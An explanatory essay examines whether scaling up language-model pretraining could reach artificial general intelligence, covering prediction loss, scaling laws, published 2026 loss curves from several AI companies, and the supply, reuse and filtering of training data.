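# Does Scaling Up Pretraining Lead to Artificial General Intelligence, and What Would Show That It Has Arrived?

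## What pretraining is, and three meanings of "continuous"

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. It is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers set by training. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of a very large dataset, most of it text, and picks up most of its knowledge. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI with the breadth of human cognitive ability. Since about 2019, many researchers have thought that the way to get AGI is to do more pretraining, with larger models and more data. Others think the method leaves out something that general intelligence requires.

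*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI slightly more firmly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, across a wide range of domains. Other definitions would change some of the answers, but this one is enough to start with.

### Predicting the next token

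Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model takes in a sequence of tokens and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then changes the model's parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. It repeats this across trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the data, because the next token in the text is always the right answer.

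A model can make some predictions just by learning common phrases. It can continue "bring the water to the" if its training text included a few recipes, but being able to add helps it continue "the train left at 14:50 and took 85 minutes, so it arrived at". *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis (Kearns, 2025), makes the general point that internet text records the results of human thinking, such as political argument and mathematical reasoning, so a model that gets better at predicting the text also gets better at modelling those results. A large part of the dispute about AGI is whether the model thereby learns to do the thinking itself.

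Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with four more questions, as in an exam paper.

Developers grade a base model on text that it has not seen. For each token they take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and average the logarithms of those probabilities with the sign reversed:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i, given all the tokens before it)

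L is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, and lower is better. A token to which the model gave a probability of one adds nothing to the sum, while a probability of one half adds 0.69 and one in ten adds 2.30. Raising e to the power L gives the perplexity, which is the number of equally likely options that would produce the same average uncertainty. The loss is also a measure of compression, as Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, describes it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). A good predictor makes it possible to store a text in fewer bits, by giving short codes to the tokens it rates as likely.

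In November 2026 OpenAI published an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, with the losses of its models since GPT-3.5. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a loss of about 0.91, and a 2026 model had a loss of about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 2.5 and 2.1. A perplexity of 2.5 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token is equivalent to a choice among two and a half equally likely options.

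The gain from more than three years of work is larger than it looks because it recurs at every token. On the same assumption, the typical probability of the right token (the geometric mean) rose from 40 to 47 percent. Over a passage of 100 tokens, that makes the whole passage about three million times more probable under the model. The loss alone doesn't show how much this is worth to anyone using the model.

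The two values also come from one test, on OpenAI's own code, and code is more regular than most prose. They depend on the tokenizer as well, the software that splits text into tokens. Longer tokens mean fewer but harder predictions. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz passes on a worry that OpenAI's figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. No model will reach a loss of zero, because text can often continue in more than one way. Pachocki says that OpenAI does not know what the lowest possible loss is.

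### What developers add after pretraining

A base model is awkward to use as an assistant, so developers train it further. The most important method today is reinforcement learning (RL). The model tries tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training procedure changes the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The model thus learns from the results of its own attempts, rather than from text that others wrote, as in pretraining. Kaplan's examples of what models learn at this stage include solving science problems, writing code and being a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

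RL also makes models better at using a chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes while working toward an answer. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for its next prediction, so the model can work through a hard problem in steps and do more calculation on it than on an easy one. In the train example above, it can write that 14:50 plus an hour is 15:50, and then add the other 25 minutes. Researchers found in 2022 that they could get this behaviour by prompting, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). OpenAI's o1 and o3, the first well-known "reasoning models", then made it central. The foundation, which runs a series of puzzle tests for AI, credits this change with the first real progress on its original puzzles. It reported that, as of March 2026, base models on their own still did poorly on them.

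None of this shows up in the pretraining loss, which developers measure on the base model. For example, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reported from Anthropic's figures that three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had practically the same loss. But their scores on Anthropic's capability index, which combines many tests into one number, rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5.

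Pachocki accepts that chain of thought greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss. He still holds that a model's abilities come from pretraining, and that prompting, fine-tuning and RL elicit abilities the base model already has. The Sonnet scores fit equally well with this view and with the view that later training creates something new, so choosing between them takes other evidence.

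### How scaling became the leading approach

In 2017, Google researchers proposed the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, for machine translation. It suited training on many processors at once, and the web supplied the text. In 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2 suggested that a bigger model trained on web text would improve at many language tasks together. The next year, Kaplan and colleagues published scaling laws, formulas that relate the loss to model size, data and compute (the amount of calculation used in training), and OpenAI's GPT-3 proved able to learn new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. According to Kearns, the compute behind language models grew tenfold every five years before the Transformer and tenfold every 1.2 years after it, and faith in the scaling laws explains much of the investment in AI in the 2020s. ChatGPT, built on GPT-3.5, and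 then GPT-4 brought these advances to the public. The ARC Prize Foundation calls the scaling of pretraining the dominant paradigm of AGI research from 2019 to 2024. In *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, Lee (2024) described a year in which the leading companies had released smaller models that did surprisingly well, but no much larger ones that did dramatically better. Toby Ord, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, adds that OpenAI did scale up by another factor of ten with GPT-4.5, but soon withdrew it, while the effort moved to RL.

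### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who calls AGI "a continuous extension of pretraining" could mean three different things, and people often offer evidence for one as if it supported another.

*Continuity of method* is the claim that developers keep using the same procedure with more data and compute. Read literally, this is false for nearly every new model, because developers also change the network design, the choice of data and the details of training. Kaplan, according to 机器之心, thinks that better algorithms have contributed so much to recent progress that the compute used for a training run has become a poor guide to a model's ability. So "the same procedure" has to be defined broadly, as training a large network on a very large dataset to predict the next token.

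*Continuity of trend* is the claim that measured progress follows one curve, whatever causes that progress. The claim is meaningless unless the measure is specified.

*Sufficiency* is the claim that scaling up pretraining is enough to reach AGI. This claim matters most, but a graph of past progress cannot establish it, because a missing ingredient might not matter until later.

The trend in AI capabilities can stay smooth when training methods change, or shift when they stay the same. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares progress before and after reasoning models arrived. On one measure, an index built from a coding test called WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted the whole period best, even though companies had introduced heavier RL and longer chains of thought during that time. The test allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch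 AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on that kind of work, which might explain the steady trend.

OpenAI's loss figures show the opposite case, in which the trend changed while the method stayed broadly the same. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Both periods include only base models, so the method was the same throughout in the coarse sense. Pachocki attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and in smaller part to AI systems helping with the work. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes as the default explanation that OpenAI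 had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years' worth of research at once. If so, the loss fell faster because a delay had ended. Two years of research does change the method in its details, so the example works only for the coarse sense of "same", but that is the only sense in which anyone could defend continuity of method.

Whether progress looks continuous also depends on whose models go into the curve. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, began to grow 90 percent faster in April 2024, about when reasoning models and RL were spreading. Another LessWrong writer, nostalgebraist, later separated the index by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. The slope of OpenAI's line roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's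 didn't do so until late 2025. Anthropic's models alone would therefore have shown a steady trend through the supposed break in April 2024.

### The argument in five premises

The case for getting to AGI by this road runs as follows.

1. Pretraining loss keeps falling as training grows.
2. Developers can get enough data of enough variety.
3. Lower loss brings broader ability.
4. Later training mostly draws out what pretraining created.
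5. General intelligence needs nothing that this recipe lacks.

If all five premises hold, continuing to scale up pretraining would be enough to reach AGI. Pachocki's essay comes close to asserting premises 1, 3 and 4. It does not argue for premise 5, although he expects lower losses to bring further "transformative capabilities" that nobody can name in advance. The ARC Prize Foundation rejects premise 5. In April 2026 it argued that reasoning models can automate work only where the base model covers the domain well and the answers can be checked exactly, whereas people can reason about things they know little about.

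Each of the three meanings of continuity depends on different parts of this list. Continuity of method requires premise 2, the supply of data, as well as the money and the chips. It doesn't strictly require premise 1, since a company could keep training larger models without any benefit, but nobody would pay for that for long.

For continuity of trend, the premises required depend on which curve is meant. A steady fall in loss requires premise 2 and a stronger form of premise 1, in which the loss falls at a predictable rate. A steady rise in ability also requires premise 3 if pretraining must be the cause. Otherwise it requires none of the five premises, because ability can rise smoothly when one method takes over as another slows down. A forecaster who only wants a date for AGI may not care which method produced the rise.

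Sufficiency has a strict and a loose version. In the strict version, nothing follows pretraining, so premise 4 drops out and premise 5 becomes very hard to defend, because today's systems owe so much of their ability to chain of thought and RL. The loose version is much more plausible and allows later training as long as it mainly elicits abilities the model already has. It needs all five premises and depends heavily on the fourth, because if RL creates many abilities, "pretraining plus a little polishing" no longer describes the recipe.

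The argument's five premises can each be likely without making its conclusion likely. Someone who is 80 percent sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, should give the whole argument about one chance in three. The premises are not independent, though. For example, strong evidence that lower loss brings broad ability would also make it more likely that later training only has to draw that ability out.

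A failed premise does not always delay AGI. If only premise 4 is false, AGI could arrive as soon as the optimists think, but through reinforcement learning, and a forecast based on pretraining loss would miss much of the progress toward it. If the data runs out, however, progress by this route may stall even though the route was a good one. If premise 5 is false, more pretraining will keep producing better predictors, perhaps very useful ones, that still fall short of general intelligence.

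## Does prediction error keep falling as training grows?

The evidence for premise 1 began with small models. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers of many sizes on different amounts of text and plotted each model's loss on logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications. The points lay close to straight lines. This pattern is called a power law, and here it means that each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by the same proportion, about 11 percent in their fit. They advised developers with more compute to use most of it for a bigger model and relatively little for more text.

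Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind overturned that advice but kept the general finding. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) they trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss of a model with N parameters after training on D tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. The second term is the extra error that comes from the model's limited size. A sets how large that error is, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as N grows. B and β do the same for the error that comes from limited data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, α at 0.34, B at 410.7 and β at 0.28. The two terms after E make up the reducible loss, the only part that more training can remove.

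Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so with a fixed amount of compute, a bigger model must train on less text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in about equal proportion. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it did better than Gopher across a wide range of tests.

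### What a hundred times the compute buys

With Chinchilla's numbers in the formula, the model term is about 0.08 and the data term about 0.16, so the reducible loss is about 0.25 and the total 1.94. Training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the tokens takes 100 times the compute. The model term then drops to 0.04 and the data term to 0.09, which roughly halves the reducible loss, to about 0.12, and lowers the total to 1.81.

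A hundredfold increase in compute, from about 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^25 FLOP, lowers the total loss by only 6 percent. The next hundredfold increase would halve the reducible part again, but that would lower the loss by only another 0.06. Each further gain takes far more compute and is smaller than the last. Even if premise 1 is true, it justifies the spending only if small reductions in loss bring large improvements in ability, which is the subject of premise 3.

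The constants are uncertain. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from a chart in the DeepMind paper and fitted the formula again. They got a floor of 1.82, and exponents of about 0.35 for model size and 0.37 for data. With their constants, the reducible loss in the example falls from about 0.16 to 0.07. The loss still falls in much the same way, but the estimated floor moved by 0.13, about as much as the whole gain from a hundredfold increase in compute. Such a fit therefore gives only a rough estimate of how much improvement is left.

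OpenAI put a formula of this kind to a harder test by using it to predict GPT-4's loss in advance. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), staff fitted a power law with a floor to models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and accurately predicted the loss GPT-4 would reach on OpenAI's internal code. Kaplan still recommends the loss as a research tool, partly because it lets developers forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the small models in OpenAI's test shared GPT-4's methods, so the result is only weak evidence of what happens when a developer changes those methods or fails to carry them out properly at the next scale.

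### The apparent stall of 2024 and 2025

By the autumn of 2024, news outlets were announcing the end of scaling. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model so far, in February 2025, and many people found it disappointing. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the news outlet Transformer, quotes Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, who believes that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

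GPT-5 followed that summer, and Epoch AI estimated that it had used less compute than GPT-4.5. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, and another such increase would have required about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining.

Part of the explanation is that OpenAI did not have enough chips. By You's estimate, it had around 500,000 GPUs, the processors used for training, at the start of 2025, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them and probably more. According to a leaked account, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. A run with a hundred times as much compute would take some 800,000 of the newer H100 chips for months. OpenAI also needed chips to run experiments and to answer users' requests, which took 44 percent of its compute by one estimate.

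After pretraining, models could also be trained to reason, which for a while gave comparable gains at a tiny fraction of the cost. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, argued that further pretraining was on hold until the returns to reasoning training fell to the level of the returns to pretraining. Transformer therefore called the episode a pause, and reported that You did not expect a new training run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027.

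At the time, nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the scaling law had failed. The loss figures now available suggest that it had not. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, gives the loss of GPT-4.5 as 0.876, against about 0.904 for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of the year before. So the bigger model did predict better. It could still disappoint as a product, as it did, because loss leaves out much of what makes a finished model useful. The growth of OpenAI's training runs stalled in 2024 and 2025, and the fall in loss stalled with it.

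### The losses that the companies published in 2026

OpenAI's series covers 13 base models, all tested on the same held-out set of the company's code. Microsoft soon added its own model, using the test set with OpenAI's permission. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's work on AI, announced that the base model of MAI-2 had scored 0.819. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that this is about level with the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the scores are directly comparable because both companies use the same tokenizer.

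| Base model | Year | Loss on OpenAI's code | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | about 0.904 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | 2.4 |
| MAI-2 (Microsoft) | 2026 | 0.819 | 2.3 |
| OpenAI's model of 2026 that solved open mathematics problems | 2026 | about 0.76 | 2.1 |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found the sharp bend in February 2026 by fitting two joined straight lines to OpenAI's points. Such a fit has four adjustable numbers: a starting level, two slopes and the date of the bend. With only about a dozen points, the estimate of the second slope depends on a handful of models released within months of each other. The fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased internal model, so the steep slope does not depend on it. However, the horizontal axis shows release dates, and a model may be released months after its pretraining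 ends.

OpenAI expects further new abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the recent rate of 0.156 a year, but more than two and a half years at the earlier rate of 0.022 a year.

But the earlier rate is an average over a very uneven period. The loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out at most fifteen months apart, so it was then falling at least about three times as fast as the average. Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and improvement again from GPT-5.3 onward. He also notes that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5. The first part of the recent fall therefore only brought OpenAI's regular models to a level it had already reached with GPT-4.5. The rest of the fall, down to 0.76, was much larger and took the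 loss below any level OpenAI had reached before.

This history makes gw's explanation, that OpenAI was catching up after a delay, easier to believe. gw notes that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the bend in the fitted line. GPT-6.2 came about five or six months later, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months. OpenAI would therefore have had time to solve its problems and then do one or more larger runs on chips it had not previously been able to use well. gw does not claim to know that this happened, only that we should prefer this explanation until there is a better one. If it is right, the steep slope should flatten once the backlog of research and chips is used up, whereas if the cause is AI systems speeding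 up the research, the slope should stay steep or get steeper.

Anthropic published its own loss curve on December 4, 2026, and Kaplan set it beside OpenAI's. Loss falls over time in both. The companies use different data, so their loss levels can't be compared, but Anthropic's curve shows that falling loss is not unique to OpenAI. According to IT之家, Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less.

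That is surprisingly little compute. The leaked account of GPT-4's training implies about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, if the chips ran at a third of their rated speed, so most Claude models of 2026 used less than about five times the compute of a model that OpenAI released in 2023. In early 2025, Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger. Mollick added this statement to an article, and Willison reproduces it on his blog. Growth since then must have been slower than Anthropic's statement to Mollick suggested, at least for most of the range. But the statement about the 2026 models covers only most of them, and Anthropic's small models count toward that majority just as its flagships do. A few models, including the ones that set Anthropic's best losses, could therefore have used well over 10^26 FLOP.

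### More compute or better methods

A scaling law relates loss to compute, but OpenAI plotted its losses against calendar time. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the chart to confirm that pretraining had kept improving while public attention was on reinforcement learning, but says he would also love to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without that plot, the published figures show that loss has fallen over time, which isn't quite the same as premise 1.

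On Toby Ord's figure, GPT-4.5 used about ten times the compute of its predecessor, and its loss was about 0.034 below GPT-4's. Reaching 0.76 would take a further fall of 0.116. If each additional factor of ten in compute brought the same 0.034, OpenAI would have needed roughly 2,600 times GPT-4.5's compute. If a change of tokenizer hid half of GPT-4.5's improvement, the multiple would still be about 50. That would mean a run of around 10^28 FLOP, ten times the size of the run that You did not expect before 2027. Both estimates are low, because they ignore diminishing returns and credit compute with the effect of everything OpenAI learned between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

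So extra compute applied to GPT-4.5's recipe cannot explain the 2026 fall in prediction error. Either methods and data improved a great deal, or the GPT-4.5 run went badly and its result understates what its compute could have achieved, or both. Even if the run went badly, OpenAI had to fix something other than the amount of compute. OpenAI credits its most recent models to research, compute, and meaningful contributions by AI systems to their design.

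Other companies' experience also suggests that methods matter a lot. According to Transformer, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any previous model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result instead of finding better algorithms. This evidence is only suggestive about the loss because it comes from finished models, which also differ in their later training.

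The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tries to measure the effect of methods directly. For each level of ability on a combined index of benchmarks, it identifies the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The slope of a line through those models gives the rate at which the required compute falls, estimated at between 16-fold and 60-fold a year. Even at the lower rate, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP one year would take about 6 × 10^24 the next, and Anthropic's small training runs would no longer be surprising.

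These numbers are for catching up, however, which is easier than leading. A company can train a cheap model on the outputs of an expensive one, which helps it match the expensive model but not surpass it. The index also scores finished models, so the estimate includes improvements in reinforcement learning that don't affect the pretraining loss. Applying a factor of 16 or 60 to OpenAI's curve would therefore be a mistake.

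*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic on Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model from the spring of 2026. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research and withheld the details. The article considers a larger training run another likely factor, and cites the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that Anthropic had scaled up or improved pretraining in particular. Anthropic had a reason to stress the human contribution, since it was answering whether AI had sped up its research. Its statement doesn't rule out a large increase in compute.

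It may be impossible to divide the credit neatly between compute and better designs. Some improvements help only at large scale. A new design that raises the exponent α in Hoffmann's formula, for example, helps a big model much more than a small one. If a company adopts such a design and also trains a bigger model, it gets a gain that neither change would have produced alone, so there is no single correct percentage to credit to compute.

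Researchers often account for better methods by using effective compute, which is the actual compute multiplied by a factor for how well the method uses it. If a new method makes each operation worth three of the old ones, a run of 10^26 FLOP counts as 3 × 10^26. The loss can stay on a smooth curve through any number of inventions when it is plotted against effective compute. Someone who believes in continuity can fairly cite that curve, but its horizontal axis now includes research ideas. A company can order chips two years ahead and use a scaling law to work out what they should achieve with its existing methods, but it can't plan on inventing a better method in the same way. A forecast that the loss will keep falling at its 2026 rate is therefore mostly a forecast about research, and the scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 don't support that part of it. Choosing better training text also lowers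 the loss without adding any operations, so some of the improvement can come from data as well.

### How far to trust the numbers

The most basic problem is that loss per token depends on the tokenizer. Suppose one company's tokens average four bytes of text and another's average five. If both models predict the same file equally well and the first has a loss of 0.80 per token, the second will have a loss of 1.00. That gap is nearly as large as all of OpenAI's progress since GPT-3.5. Suleyman suggests that companies instead report bits per byte, which is a model's total error on a text divided by the text's length in bytes, so that the result doesn't depend on how the tokenizer splits the text. Companies would still need a common test set, and Suleyman himself says that Microsoft's access to OpenAI's test set was a special case.

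Within OpenAI's series, the unit matters most at the possible change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokens are longer and OpenAI did not correct for this, the chart understates progress across that change, and the long flat stretch is partly an artifact of it. The steep part from 2026 is more reliable, provided that OpenAI kept the same tokenizer after GPT-4o.

Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but grants that it is possible and that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. A small test set is less of a problem for comparing models than for measuring their exact loss, because every model is tested on the same files and an easy set of files helps them all. It becomes a serious problem if some models have an advantage on those files. For instance, OpenAI's newer training data might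 contain code that closely resembles the test code, since programmers copy and adapt their own work. The loss would then fall without any general improvement in prediction.

Microsoft's result is some evidence against this. Its model, MAI-2, scored 0.819, far below GPT-4.5. An advantage that came only from OpenAI's private code should not have helped Microsoft, unless Microsoft's training data included similar material. But this is only one model, and its score does not provide evidence about the lowest part of the curve, between 0.819 and 0.76.

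A more ordinary explanation, which would apply to both companies, is that the test consists of code and AI companies have put great effort into models that write code. Raschka lists the share of code in the training mix among the unglamorous decisions behind better pretraining. Raising that share would probably make a company's loss on code fall faster than its loss on novels or legal opinions. Pachocki accepts a version of this point for GPT-2 and GPT-3, which trained on different material, so their ability to predict code is a poor guide to their general ability. He chose the code figures because OpenAI relies on them most. OpenAI has not published a matching series on ordinary prose, which would show how much of the recent fall is particular to code, so the claim that "prediction error is falling seven times faster" applies only to predicting code for now.

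PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a broader objection from researchers at Google DeepMind, that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. They are right, but the objection concerns how much falling loss matters and does not count against premise 1.

The unknown floor matters more as the loss gets lower. Between GPT-5.2 and the model at 0.76, OpenAI's loss fell by roughly 0.14. If the floor for this code is 0.40, that removed a little over a quarter of the reducible error. If the floor is 0.70, it removed about 70 percent, and OpenAI's target range of 0.68 to 0.70 would be out of reach for any model. Pachocki expects progress on the measure to slow near the floor, while each small gain represents a larger step in intelligence. Even if he is right, the measure becomes hard to interpret just when people would most want to rely on it. If OpenAI's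 next few models had losses of 0.73, 0.72 and 0.72, nobody could tell from the losses alone whether pretraining had stopped working or the models had learned nearly everything this test can measure.

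## What larger and more varied data contributes

Premise 2 is that developers can get enough data of enough variety. Quantity means the number of tokens, quality means how much a model learns from each one, and variety means how many different subjects, formats and tasks the tokens cover. Improving one of these can reduce another. For example, a strict filter raises quality but throws away most of the text, often including most of the unusual text.

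### Better data against better models

In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han published an experiment that compared progress in data with progress in model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025 they took one published model recipe and one public dataset. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The earliest dataset is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest is UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to search scrapes of the whole web for the text most likely to improve a model.

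Patel and Han trained combinations of recipe and dataset at five compute budgets, the largest 10^19 FLOP, and looked for the best model size at each budget. They couldn't fairly compare losses between models trained on different data, so they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks of mostly multiple-choice questions. They then asked how much less compute a newer recipe or dataset needed to match an older one's score.

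Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient (1.51-fold a year), and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient (1.24-fold a year). Changing both together gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 would give 44-fold, so the two gains overlap or the method overstates at least one of them. Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a dataset effect explains 88 percent of the variation in scores. But that calculation applies to benchmark scores, not compute, and uses only one training run per combination of recipe and dataset.

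Patel and Han acknowledge that the result may not carry over to frontier models. GPT-4 took about two million times as much compute as their largest runs. A small model has little capacity, so useless text crowds out useful text, whereas a large model can absorb both. Much model research has also gone into making enormous training runs possible, by keeping them stable and fitting them into memory, and an experiment at 10^19 FLOP does not measure that contribution. The result also depends on the choice of benchmarks, since different data would probably have done better on a coding test.

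The experiment is therefore good evidence that data quality matters a lot for small models. It is weaker evidence about quantity, because most of the datasets were selected from the same public archive of web pages, Common Crawl. Developers can't keep improving their data indefinitely by selecting from a fixed archive.

Some companies report much larger gains. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) claims that the company, which develops coding models, matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about one fiftieth of the compute. Magic chose the test sets, which include its own code, and the outside check it describes covered only the competitors' scores. Magic attributes the gain to tens of changes to architecture, optimizer, training objective and data, so even if the claim is right, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from data.

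### How much text there is

*Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), written for Epoch AI, projected that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, June 2024) revised the estimate, putting the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It gave an 80 percent interval of 2026 to 2032 for when models would use all of it. According to Data Stewards, the AI Index, a report that tracks trends in the field, repeats those dates.

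The estimate rose because of two discoveries. Carefully filtered web pages turned out to be at least as good for training as books and scientific papers, which multiplied the stock of high-quality text by five. Models could also train on the same text several times, which multiplied the effective stock by another two to five.

How soon the text runs out depends heavily on how developers use it. For a given amount of compute, training on about 20 tokens per parameter gives the best model. But a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run afterwards, so developers often "overtrain". Meta trained Llama 3-70B at about ten times that ratio, and Patel and Han estimate that some frontier models reach up to 100 times. A run of 10^26 FLOP, more than most of the Claude models of 2026 used, needs about 18 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter. At 100 times that ratio, the same run needs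 about 180 trillion, more than half of the estimated stock.

At the standard ratio of training tokens to model parameters, there is enough text for a run of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, hundreds of times the size of Anthropic's typical runs in 2026. A developer short of text can train a larger model on the tokens it has, and Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this would allow up to another hundredfold increase in compute before progress levels off. Larger models cost more to run, so a shortage would first raise the cost of running models. For quantity alone, premise 2 looks safe for a few more years.

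### Ways around a shortage

The simplest remedy is to train on the same text again. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) recounts a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues, which found that up to four epochs, or passes through the data, were nearly as good as fresh text, and that the gains fell off quickly after that.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition directly. They trained a model several times over on a fixed text and found how much fresh text would have given the same loss in a single pass:

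value of a repeated token = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

The value of repeated training data can be measured by how much fresh text would work equally well. If two passes over a billion tokens work as well as one pass over 1.9 billion, each repeated token is worth 0.9 of a fresh one. Chai and Xiong measured values between 0.87 and 1.02 for the second pass. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five passes for models trained at up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes for models trained at 300.

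The best number of epochs, or passes over a fixed body of text, fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. In the fitted curves, adding compute beyond a certain point made predictions worse, however it was divided between a larger model and more epochs. A fixed body of text therefore limits how large a model is worth training.

Better training methods can move that limit. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports lower losses from methods that include repacking the text into new sequences for each epoch. But the paper tested models only up to 1.5 billion parameters and did not test mixture-of-experts models, a common design in which each token uses only part of the network.

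Another remedy is to filter less. DCLM-Baseline, a filtered dataset, keeps only about 3.8 trillion of the 240 trillion tokens in its Common Crawl pool. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared a sample of 670 million unfiltered tokens with five filtered versions of it. For their smallest model, the unfiltered text looked unlikely ever to beat four of the five. Models with at least 330 million parameters, given enough passes over the data, reached a lower loss when trained on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version. Some of these models improved when the researchers added documents with the words in random order, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appear together.

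This supports Patel and Han's suspicion that careful selection matters less to large models. But Mohri and colleagues predict that the whole 240-trillion-token pool would beat one standard filtered version only at around 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times their estimate of the largest current pretraining runs, so filtering will probably remain worthwhile for years. The 10^30 figure is a very long extrapolation from samples of at most 10 billion tokens.

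Developers can also have models write new training text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues at Meta trained more than 1,000 models on web text, synthetic text or mixtures of the two. Replacing a third of the web text with paraphrases of web pages let models reach the same loss five to ten times faster at the larger data budgets. Training only on paraphrases gave no speedup, and training only on model-written textbooks did clearly worse than training on ordinary web pages. The models had at most 3 billion parameters, and the fitted curves suggest that synthetic text helps less as models grow.

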